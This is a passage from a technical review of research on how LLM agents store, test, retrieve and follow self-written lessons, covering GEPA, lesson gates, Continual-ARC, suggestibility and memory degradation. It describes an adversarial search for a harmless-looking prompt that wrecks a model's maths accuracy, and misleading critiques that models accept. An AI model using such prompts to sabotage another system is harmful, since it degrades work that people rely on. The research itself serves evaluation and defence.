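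The selection test was also too small to be reliable. In the branch experiment, it used eight spare games for each model and kind of game. If a rule lowers the true success rate from 25% to 5%, eight independent games with the rule will still produce at least as many successes as eight without it about one time in five. If a rule doubles the true rate from 5% to 10%, the games with the rule will produce more successes less than half the time.

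Ray and Goyal caution that their results come from small models playing text games. In the successful condition, people supplied both the rules and the labels, so its 5-point gain is an upper bound for a system that has to learn on its own. They did not run matched tests of Reflexion, ExpeL or training the model's weights. The results show that a model that can follow a rule can't necessarily discover one, though a stronger model might do much better at discovery.

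### When reflective search works

The search method in the last row of the table, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), has performed much better in other tests. It rewrites the prompts in a program without changing the model's weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on programs that call a language model one or more times in a set order, such as one that answers a question by searching Wikipedia, summarising what it found and searching again.

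In each round, GEPA runs the program on a few training tasks. A feedback function returns a score and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer missed. A model reads the current prompt, the record of the run and the feedback, then rewrites the prompt for one part of the program. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

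GEPA chooses the next prompt to improve from a pool, because a search that only improved the best prompt so far would often get stuck. The pool contains every prompt with the top score on at least one validation task, except those that another prompt matches or beats on every task. A prompt with a mediocre average stays in the pool if it is the only one that solves a particular task. On four sets of tasks, this method raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when the search always started from the best prompt.

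Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. GRPO used 24,000 scored runs for each set of tasks. The scores below, out of 100, are for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
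| PUPA (using another model without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

GEPA won on five of the six with far fewer runs, while GRPO won clearly on competition mathematics. The comparison may overstate GEPA's advantage, since GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and made IFBench worse. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs for reinforcement learning. GEPA's result therefore shows that written lessons can beat reinforcement learning when runs are limited, as they are for most companies.

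The prompts contain real lessons. For the second Wikipedia search, GEPA produced an instruction to look for what the first search missed instead of rewording the question. In the prompt's example, the question is about the population of a whole region but the first article covers only a small parish, so the next search should name the region. This rule has a trigger and an action, which most of the rules from the text games lacked. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model, by 9 points.

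Several differences could explain why the same method did so little for the text games. In a program with fixed parts, the software can trace each output to the part that produced it, and the grader can sometimes comment on each part separately. After a failed search, for example, the feedback can come before the next search begins. Much of the credit assignment is therefore done before the model starts to reflect. In a text game, each action changes the situations that follow, and the reward may not come until the end. This explanation fits GEPA's results with Qwen3 8B, where nearly two thirds of the total gain came from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve repeated document searches.

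GEPA also had an easier task and more runs in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, who developed separate prompts for each set of tasks, with at least 1,839 runs each. In the text games, it had to find one policy per model for all eight kinds of game in about 320 runs. Model strength probably matters as well. Qwen3 8B is hardly bigger than the models that played the games, so size alone can't explain the difference, but it is newer, and the older models in the text games had to write the rules as well as follow them. ReasoningBank's gains with Gemini 2.5 also suggest that more capable models can draw useful lessons from their own records. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

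### When the agent marks its own work

GEPA depends on a grader that knows the right answer. Shi and colleagues studied agents without such a grader. Their benchmark has seven text games, including Minesweeper, Tetris, Snake and a chess-like puzzle about the exact positions of many pieces. The agent first practises under lenient rules, such as extra lives in Minesweeper. It predicts the score of each move it makes, while the software hides the true scores. It then plays a harder version of the game using what it has kept from practice.

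Researchers tested seven commercial models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and compared 116,117 of the models' predictions with the true scores. In five games, the models were right about whether a move had earned points 82% to 88% of the time, but most moves earn nothing, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. In a game of repeated cooperation and betrayal, accuracy fell to 67%. In the chess-like puzzle it was 50%, and the models credited themselves with unearned points on 37% of moves.

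More accurate judging did not lead to more improvement. The correlation between a model's accuracy during a stretch of practice and its gain in the next test was −0.01 overall, and only 0.07 in the game with the strongest link. Each test had only three games, so random variation could be hiding a modest relationship. But a model can be good at recognising bad moves without being good at working out what to do next time.

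The benchmark also compared agents reading their raw practice history with agents reading a summary of tips they had written. Summaries led to more improvement in 25 of the 49 pairings of model and game, and raw history in 21, with three ties. Summaries did best in Tetris, where they led to more improvement in five of seven pairings. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote Tetris tips that apply to any board: look at both the current and the next block, try different rotations, and keep the surface low and free of holes.

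GPT-4o's advice for Snake was to move towards the food while avoiding walls, obstacles and the snake's own body. This is true, but any player who knows the rules already knows it. The hard part is working out which move achieves this on a particular board. The model's score on the harder version fell from 1 to 0. The advice resembles the nine rules from the text games that were plausible but too general to help.

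### Lessons that help nearby and harm elsewhere

A lesson that passes a test on the original task may still do harm on other tasks. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured this by having an agent write a lesson after each task and adding the lesson to its memory untested. For a lesson $u$ and a group of tasks $\mathcal{C}$, they calculated the average change in score:

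$$\Delta_{\mathcal{C}}(u) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}}\big[J(\Theta \oplus u, x) - J(\Theta, x)\big]$$

$J$ is the agent's score on task $x$, $\Theta$ is the original agent, and $\Theta \oplus u$ is the same agent with the lesson added. The tasks fall into four groups, illustrated here with the rule "run the lock command before every submission". The first group repeats the original task with small changes, such as another upgrade of the date library. The second has new tasks that need the same behaviour, such as upgrading the web-request library. The third has tasks that look similar but need different behaviour, such as upgrading a library in a repository without a lock file. The fourth has tasks the agent already handles well, such as correcting the documentation.

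Many lessons raised scores on new tasks of the intended kind but lowered them on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons without conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on these lookalike tasks and on tasks the agent had previously solved. Adding a condition afterwards could remove some of the harm and keep the benefit, which suggests that the advice in those lessons was sound but applied too broadly.

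The damage can outweigh the benefit even if the lesson works perfectly where it belongs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule raises success by 20 percentage points on the 10% of future tasks it fits, and lowers it by 10 points on another 30% that only look similar. The average change is

$$0.10 \times 20 - 0.30 \times 10 = -1 \text{ point}$$

An agent that tested the rule only on the task that produced it would see the 20-point gain and keep it.

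### What a gate has to check

A gate is a test that a lesson must pass before the wrapper stores it. Tang and colleagues' gate requires each lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and which program can check that result. In their example, the lesson applies when a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and dates. The agent should then select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching, and the software can confirm that the search contains both. A lesson in this form can be shown to be wrong, unlike a vague one such as "be careful with travel dates".

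The gate runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of test tasks. By default, eight tasks check whether the lesson helps on new cases of the intended kind. Another 16 try to make it fail, using lookalikes and cases at the edge of its stated condition, and 16 more come from tasks that the agent already solves. The system keeps the lesson if

$$\hat{G} \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} \le 0.05, \qquad \hat{D}_{\text{reg}} \le 0.01$$

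$\hat{G}$ is the average gain on the intended tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1. $\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of hostile tests on which the lesson lowers the score or doesn't have the expected effect. $\hat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on tasks the agent could already do. If a lesson helps but its failures share a feature that a narrower condition would exclude, the system rewrites the condition once and repeats the tests. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

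In one run, the gate kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that met the threshold for gain and would have passed a gate that checked only for improvement. Those 101 failed 22.82% of the hostile tests on average, compared with 1.28% for the lessons it kept. When Tang and colleagues removed the hostile tests, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena's web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the checking programs with a language model's judgment lowered success further, to 36.7%.

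These thresholds are stricter than the number of tests can support. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so only a lesson with no failures should pass. (The average of 1.28% among the lessons kept suggests that the run used more tests than the default, or counted failures differently.) But a lesson that misfires on 10% of such cases would pass 16 tests without a failure nearly one time in five. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the gate would need 59 tests without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the gate that accounts for this uncertainty, but their experiments use plain averages.

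Testing also takes many runs. Trying one lesson on 40 test tasks, each run with and without it, takes 80 runs, and the system can propose three lessons after every task. This could be practical for a coding agent whose builds take seconds, but probably not for one whose tasks take an hour or need a person to judge the result. Raising the thresholds doesn't solve the problem either. Ray and Goyal tried this on saved results from simple game-playing programs that followed built-in routines. The stricter gate accepted six rules instead of ten, and success fell from 56.7% to 46.2% because the gate had rejected useful rules.

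Reading a lesson carefully takes less work than testing it on a model, but can miss serious harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that would make a model do worse without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that mixed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with the usual answer-formatting instruction. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with that instruction's placeholder instead of an answer. A reviewer reading the prompt would probably have judged the remarks pointless but harmless.

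Some failures have no useful lesson, and the lesson writer needs to be able to conclude this. *FIRE* classified failures in video processing, large-scale editing and query optimisation as gaps in the model's ability. It also wrote no rule for legal chess moves, because it found no reliable point at which the surrounding software could anticipate the mistake and intervene. ReasoningBank, by contrast, prompts its lesson writer to explain every failure and how to avoid it, even when no advice could have prevented it.

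## Does the model find and follow a lesson when it needs it?

A lesson that passes every test in a gate can still fail to help with the next task. Retrieval may never put it in the context, or the model may read it and act as before. Both failures lead to a repeated mistake, but the first calls for better retrieval and the second for a clearer lesson or a different model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) separates them with two checks. The first uses a judge model to decide whether each retrieved entry is relevant to the question. The second compares the model's answers with and without the memory. If the entries are relevant but the model gives the same wrong answer either way, retrieval is not the problem.

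### Three routes into the context

Most wrappers use similarity search. The software takes the number lists that an embedding model produces for the new task and a stored item, $u$ and $v$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The system puts the items with the highest values into the context. This takes little compute, but it finds texts that resemble the task, which may not be the ones the agent needs. Suppose someone asks the coding agent to get the billing program running on a new server. The request doesn't resemble the rule about lock files, but the agent may need that rule if it has to upgrade a library halfway through, after the search has finished.

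Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, examined whether lessons from more similar tasks are more useful, using a memory system from IBM's products. The system compares the current task with the tasks that produced each lesson. The average similarity was 0.463 for tasks where results improved with the lessons and 0.468 for tasks where results got worse, so a closer match did not predict a better result.

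Fixed injection puts the same text into every context, which can be the whole store, a summary or a short selection. Every included item is always available, but the model has to read all of the text on every task. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, compared fixed injection with retrieval on six models and seven sets of questions. A model first answered practice questions and wrote a critique of each answer after seeing the correct one. Retrieving the five most similar examples with their critiques raised accuracy on new questions by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for a fixed summary of all the critiques and 8.1 for the two together. The summary left out the individual examples, so part of its disadvantage may come from lost detail.

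The third route is to give the agent a search tool or a folder of files and let it look for lessons itself. It can then search mid-task, when the need becomes clear, but only if something prompts it to look. Lorica (2026) reports in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that older models in Anthropic's experiments sometimes needed explicit instructions to read their notes, test assumptions and save what they had verified. One such model scored 0.641 with more detailed instructions and 0.364 without them.

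### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the same problems recur. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of numbers into another, and the agent must produce the output for a new grid. It can request up to eight demonstrations, which are solved examples of the rule, and it fails after eight wrong answers. The agent loses 1 point for each demonstration or wrong answer, and the full budget of 16 points for an unsolved puzzle.

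The agent works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid each time, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer. Every puzzle carries a label that identifies its rule, which should make retrieval easier than in a company, where recurring problems have no such label. Each puzzle starts a new conversation, and only what the wrapper has saved carries over.

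After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system and test it on 100 new grids for the old rules and on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They compare it with the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle. If $U$ is the average share of the budget that the agent spends with memory, and $U_0$ the share without it, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

A value of 0 means memory saved nothing, and 1 means the agent solved everything at no cost. The main results are for the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, both in an agent wrapper called prime-agent. The table also includes three other systems. A demonstration cache replays the examples the agent has already bought. A program library stores one tested program per rule and runs it when the label returns. The third system, in the last row, is Qwen with its weights trained to imitate GLM.

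| | Qwen, old rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, old rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| prime-agent with expert instructions | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

As shipped, the wrapper produced no saving for Qwen. GLM's saving of 0.12 could be due to chance, although its average over three runs was a clearer 0.25. Both models would have done better with a cache that just stored the examples they had already obtained. On unfamiliar rules, only training the weights produced a measurable saving, and part of that came from the model learning to operate the wrapper. Without this training, Qwen often failed to write a usable action, which ended 48% to 68% of its puzzles in the wrapper.

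GLM did poorly even though it had saved 106 entries, with at least one rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types. At the start of each puzzle, the wrapper listed at most six entries, cut each one off after a few lines, and chose them before the puzzle appeared. GLM returned 154 times to a puzzle type for which it already had an entry, and the list included that entry only 40 times (26%).

On the 40 returns with the right entry in view, GLM solved every puzzle, bought an average of 0.88 demonstrations and spent 10.6% of the budget. On the other 114, it solved 108, bought an average of 2.11 demonstrations and spent 23.7%, close to the 24.7% it spent on returning puzzles when it had no memory. GLM could have made up for the gaps by searching the store itself, but it searched or read the store on only 43 of the 154 returns. If the right entry had been in view every time and had worked as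 well, GLM would have spent an average of 10.6% on these returns instead of about 20%. This estimate is optimistic because the wrapper did not choose the 40 returns at random, and they may have included easier puzzles.

### Stores with no way back

Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available wrappers: prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw. None of the three saved a measurable amount as shipped, and each failed at a different point.

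In prime-agent, a lesson disappears at the end of the session unless the model marks it as global. GPT-6 Luna never did this in 600 sessions, so every session began with an empty store. Some of prime-agent's bundled tools failed to load in these runs, though the model could still write to the store directly. With a prompt after each puzzle to save anything that might help later, the share saved rose to 0.42.

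Openclaw saved little even when asked. It wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run, many of them named after a particular puzzle type. But across 329 logged returns to familiar puzzles, the agent only once opened a note named after the puzzle it was working on. The wrapper loaded only one central memory file at the start of a session, and the agent had never written to that file.

Hermes-agent, by contrast, loaded its stored skills on almost every return, but they contained mostly general advice, such as how to analyse examples, and did not reduce spending. In one run, it retrieved material about the specific puzzle on 46 returns. It solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the others, perhaps because it had written more notes about the hard puzzles.

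Better instructions fixed all three problems. Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each puzzle type, test it on the demonstrations, save it in a named folder and look there first when the type returned. The agents then opened the right program on 75% to 100% of returns, and the share saved rose to between 0.62 and 0.72. These instructions are also a lesson delivered by fixed injection. They take up little room because they point to the knowledge, which stays in the files. A company would still need someone who knows which kind of entry is worth storing, as the researchers did here.

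### In the context, but without effect

A model with access to the right text may not open it or use it correctly. In another version of the experiment, GLM played first and left its programs for Qwen. Qwen opened the right program in 7 of the last 50 puzzles when it had no instructions to look for the programs, and in 30 when it did. It opened a correct program before buying any demonstrations in 22 puzzles, but solved only 14 of those at no cost. In two of the other eight, it retyped the grid with an error and ran the program on the wrong input.

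Lenton and colleagues then put all 71 of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, into every request, so that the model no longer had to look for them. Qwen's share saved on old rules rose from 0.34 to 0.64, about as much as training its weights had achieved, so most of its remaining difficulty had been in finding the programs. GLM, by contrast, had the code for a library of 131 functions from which the puzzles' rules are built in its opening message, but used the library in fewer than one attempt in ten. It wrote ordinary Python the rest of the time, and spent no less when it did use the library.

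Stored facts can go unused too. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on simulated office tasks in which details changed between sessions. For example, a customer's refund was agreed in one session, changed in a second and paid in a third. With similarity search, GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its context in 55 sessions and acted on it in 30 of them. In the other sessions, the model probably often saw both the old and new values and chose the wrong one, because the search could return them together with nothing to show which was newer. Success rates on these tasks were 75% to 100% with stores that overwrote the old value, compared with 35% to 70% with similarity search.

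Models also often fail to act on preferences they remember. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), even the best systems tested acted appropriately on no more than two thirds of the preferences they remembered. Adding the memory system Mem0 to GPT-4o mini raised this rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. The paper suggests that a good memory helps partly by presenting information in a form the model can act on.

### Suggestibility

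Some models accept outside reasoning more readily than others. Hassell and colleagues call this suggestibility and measure it by giving a model two kinds of critique on the question it has to answer. The writer of the honest critique sees the correct answer, and the writer of the misleading one sees a wrong answer presented as correct. Suggestibility is the difference in accuracy:

$$S = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{honest critique}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{misleading critique})$$

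For example, GPT-5 ranked lists of items correctly 81.6% of the time without help, 100% with honest critiques and 26.0% with misleading ones, which gives a suggestibility $S$ of 74 points. This $S$ is unrelated to the share saved.

Hassell and colleagues then compared suggestibility with how much each model gained from a memory of critiques. More suggestible models tended to gain more, but the relationship was loose. Across the 42 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation was 0.402 (p = 0.008), which suggests that suggestibility accounts for about 16% of the variation in rank. The combinations share six models and seven question sets, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

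The correlation fell almost to zero (0.077) when the gain was measured against a model that saw similar past examples with the correct answers but no critiques. Suggestibility may therefore help predict whether a model benefits from information in its context, but it doesn't predict whether a written lesson will add anything to plain examples. This makes sense because, in the suggestibility test, the model sees a critique of the same question it is answering, with the supposed answer stated. A model can accept such a hint without being able to apply a lesson from a different question.

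Very low suggestibility seems to limit learning. Llama 4 Scout, the least suggestible model, sometimes gave the wrong answer even when an honest critique included the right one, and critiques beat both baselines on only three of the seven question sets.

High suggestibility hurts performance when the lesson is wrong. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests, an agent followed a rule, drawn from several attempts, to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. When it received five items, it concluded it had reached the last page and failed a task it had passed without memory. The agent passed again after someone rewrote the rule to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty.

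### Lessons that contradict training

A model should be harder to persuade when training has already given it an answer, and Hassell and colleagues found some support for this. Four of their question sets were about the tastes of anonymous users, which no model could have known. On those sets, five of the six models scored 98 to 100 on suggestibility. Another set was about which of two papers a medical article cited. The models answered 86% to 90% of those questions correctly without help, and their suggestibility scores ranged from 16 to 52.

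Prior knowledge did not always keep a model from accepting a false critique, though. On true-or-false medical statements, GPT-5 was right 70% of the time without help and 0.4% of the time with misleading critiques. Resistance seems to depend on what the model learned in training, how well it can already do the task, and perhaps whether it can check the critique. The experiment did not vary these factors separately. It also used false critiques, whereas a model in a wrapper more often has to accept a true lesson that goes against its habits.

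Training can also distort a lesson while the model is writing it. Hassell and colleagues noticed that the model writing the critiques sometimes kept arguing for its own wrong belief after it was given the correct answer. They reduced the problem by having the model restate the correct answer and judge the original attempt before writing an explanation. This suggests that a lesson that contradicts a common assumption should state the correct action first, and someone should check that the explanation supports it.

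### Many lessons at once

A larger store gives the wrapper more lessons to inject, and models find it harder to follow many instructions together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models followed individual instructions fairly well but were less and less likely to satisfy all of them as the number grew. Much of this is arithmetic. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chances of following all of them are

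$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{80} \approx 0.02$$

for 10 and 80 rules. This matches the pattern in a study by Eliav, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested between 10 and 160 rules. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a later paper that summarises the result, almost no answer was free of violations by 80 rules with any of the five models, however Eliav formatted the list or wherever it appeared.

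In *When Instructions Multiply*, some individual instructions also became much harder to follow when others were present. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop in compliance in nearly all models beyond 15 constraints. A rule's position also affects compliance, but the effect differs between models. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the decline in compliance to interference between instructions and notes that a model drops them without raising an error. Having a model group the rules, merge duplicates and state which take precedence helped weak models a lot, but made little difference to strong ones or made them worse.

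These studies mostly use rules that all apply to the same answer. A memory store also holds lessons that don't apply to the current task, such as a lesson about lock files when the agent is correcting a spelling mistake. This may be why Jayaram and colleagues found that a long list of lessons could still help on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 tasks without memory and 89.3% with all 191 of its lessons in the context. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, and 55.4% with a selection of about 29.

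The gap between 51.2% and 55.4% is seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. They also compared the selections on the test tasks themselves, which favours whichever selection happened to do best. The difference in token use is clearer, since the full list increased it by about half for gpt-oss-120b and the selection by about 5%.

### What one lesson is worth

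The effect of a lesson depends on how often it applies, how often the agent finds it, how often the agent follows it, and how much it helps then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lesson raises success by 30 percentage points when the agent follows it, and that it applies to 20% of tasks. Retrieval finds it on 26% of those tasks, about the rate at which prime-agent listed GLM's rules, and the agent follows it 80% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, it adds

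$$0.20 \times 0.26 \times 0.80 \times 30 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

Getting the agent to follow the lesson every time would add only another 0.3 points, while finding it every time would add about 3.6. The wrapper could achieve the second by injecting the lesson into every context. If this distracts the model enough to cost 1 point on each of the other 80% of tasks, the total gain is

$$0.20 \times 0.80 \times 30 - 0.80 \times 1 = 4 \text{ points}$$

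Constant injection is therefore more than three times as valuable for this lesson, even with the distraction. For a lesson that applies to 2% of tasks, the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.1 points with retrieval and a loss of 0.5 with constant injection. The two methods are equally good when a lesson applies to about 5% of tasks. A store with a few common lessons and many rare ones needs both, and IBM's wrapper combines them by default. It always includes the lessons that at least three attempts produced independently, and uses similarity search to add a few of the others.

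## Why can a growing memory make an agent worse?

As its memory grows over hundreds of tasks, an agent can perform worse than it did with a small memory, or with none. Deleting bad entries helps only if the grader can identify them, and a model that tidies the memory can destroy good entries.

### Copying old answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through long series of tasks and compared each answer with the past answers in the agent's context. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and a memory system that saves every answer then stores the repeated mistake too.

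One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicted a car's path, and a third classified network traffic by type of attack. They mostly ran on GPT-4o mini, and each handled 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Their stores held past tasks with the agent's full answers, not written lessons, and began with 100 to 180 examples. The wrapper followed one of four policies for adding to the store. It added nothing, every answer, the answers a model approved, or only the answers that agreed with the known correct one. The last policy simulates a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

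| What the store keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every answer | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Answers a model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Correct answers | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| Correct answers, minus records that served badly | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

Agents that kept every answer did worse than agents that kept only the starting examples, although the difference for network attacks was only 3 tasks in 1,200. The starting examples were themselves a small, fixed memory, so this does not show that the agents would have done better with no memory. For health records, the agent that kept only correct answers stored fewer than half as many entries as the one that kept every answer, and it got almost three times as many questions right.

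To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past answers with the correct paths. An agent that kept every answer fell further behind this corrected version over time, as did one that kept only the answers a model approved. The agent that kept only correct answers started behind the corrected version but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

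A simple calculation shows how copying can take an agent below the no-memory baseline. Assume that it answers correctly 80% of the time after reading a correct example, 20% after reading a wrong one and 60% with no example. If each round's answers become the next round's examples, the share of correct answers $x$ changes as follows:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + 0.2\,(1 - x_t)$$

Starting from examples that are all correct, the agent's score falls from 80% to 68%, then to 61%, and eventually settles at 50%. A grader that blocks 70% of wrong answers and accepts all right ones would hold the score at about 74%. Even a mediocre grader can prevent most of the decline. This fits ReasoningBank's finding that graders with 70% to 90% accuracy led to similar results.

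Some records are poor guides even though their answers are correct. A question about a patient's first admission and one about the latest admission can use nearly the same words but need different code. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Their remedy is to track how well the agent does on the tasks for which retrieval returns each record. If record $i$ has come up $n_i$ times and $\Phi_m$ is the grade on the $m$-th of those tasks, the wrapper deletes the record once $n_i$ passes a minimum and

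$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed threshold. This rule produced the last row of the table. It does not fully solve credit assignment, since the health-record agent read four examples at a time and a good one could take the blame for the other three.

A second rule deletes records that retrieval has rarely picked in the recent past. It cut the store of correct health-record answers from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering accuracy, so most of the store was dead weight. The two rules together left 248 entries and 42.88% accuracy. (The published formula for combining them would delete only records that meet both conditions, but the store ended up smaller than under either rule alone, which suggests that meeting one condition was enough.)

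These results depend on a reliable grader. When a model judged which records to add and which to delete, deleting records that had performed poorly lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below the score with the starting examples alone. Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points from selective addition and combined deletion over keeping everything. In their published scores, the gain is about 17 points when records are graded against the correct answers and 4.5 when the model grades them.

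### When new entries crowd out old ones

An agent can also get worse when the wrapper stores written lessons. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 programming tasks with two older memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM). At regular points they froze the memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks of the series and on 50 tasks it had never seen. Both systems helped at first, but later the agent did worse with either one than without memory. This happened even on the first 50 tasks, although the memory contained lessons from those same tasks. On the unseen tasks, the agent fell below the no-memory baseline sooner.

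After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and AWM 270. The better of the two scored 62% on the early tasks and 60% on the new ones. Song and colleagues' own system, Hippo, held 83 entries and scored 86% and 82%. Hippo's leads of 12 and 11 tasks out of 50 are large, but they come from one series of tasks in one order.

Song and colleagues suggest two causes but do not test them separately. Wrong or overgeneral lessons may enter the store and keep being retrieved, and new entries may crowd useful ones out of the limited space in the context. To illustrate crowding, suppose a wrapper retrieves the five entries that look closest to the task, and every entry besides the one the agent needs has a 1% chance of looking closer than it. The needed entry would make the top five more than 99% of the time in a store of 83 entries, but only about 21% of the time in a store of 665.

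A large memory need not make an agent worse. Jayaram and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with all 191 of its lessons in the context than with none. The agent did not need to search for lessons, so none could displace another, and the lessons came from a fixed collection, so earlier ones did not influence later ones.

Hippo writes less to begin with. It runs eight attempts at a task with the same frozen model and the same retrieved lessons. A judge model looks for attempts that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons, and the system writes a short reflection on each. If all eight attempts succeeded through sound reasoning, it stores nothing. Otherwise a model compares the attempts and proposes one lesson, including the conditions in which it applies. The system then retrieves similar lessons from the store and checks for overlap and contradiction. It can discard the new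 lesson, add it, or add a replacement and delete the old entry, but it never edits an entry in place.

One WebArena task was to create a private project on a GitLab site, where developers share code, and add two named people to it. Only one of the eight attempts succeeded. In several, the agent followed a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators", which opened a help page instead of the membership form. Hippo's lesson was that the link leads to documentation, and that the agent must instead go to the members page and confirm that every person appears in the list. On each of four similar tasks, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in none without it.

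The one success among the eight may have been important. Lessons from tasks on which most attempts succeeded raised success on later tasks by 23.0 percentage points, compared with 13.0 for lessons from tasks on which most attempts failed. When every attempt had failed, the gain was 3.3 points. A failed attempt shows what to avoid, but the writer has to guess what would work unless another attempt succeeded.

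Song and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with simple success and failure labels lowered the success rate by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points on the five WebArena sites. The biggest loss was on the map site, where answers such as "N/A" could count as correct even if the agent had searched incompletely or hit an error, and the system then stored an abandoned search as a good example.

To measure the effect of consolidation, Song and colleagues also ran a version of Hippo that only added lessons. After 400 programming tasks, this version scored 72% on the early tasks and 66% on the new ones. These scores were 14 and 16 percentage points below full Hippo's, but still ahead of the older systems'. Consolidation therefore accounts for part of Hippo's lead, and better lessons, along with any differences in retrieval, account for the rest.

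Old entries can become wrong when the world changes. An agent with an outdated address, for example, may never look for the new one. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a test with changing facts in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one without memory scored 0.31.

### Details lost in rewriting

Having a model condense a crowded memory can make an agent less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), reports a case in which an agent working on AppWorld's simulated apps kept its lessons in a single document that a model rewrote in full at each step. At step 60, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without the document.

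A model that has to reproduce a long text may summarise it instead. In this case, the model dropped 99% of the lessons in one rewrite without being told to, and the wrapper saved the summary over the original. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. Their example shows that it can happen, but not how often.

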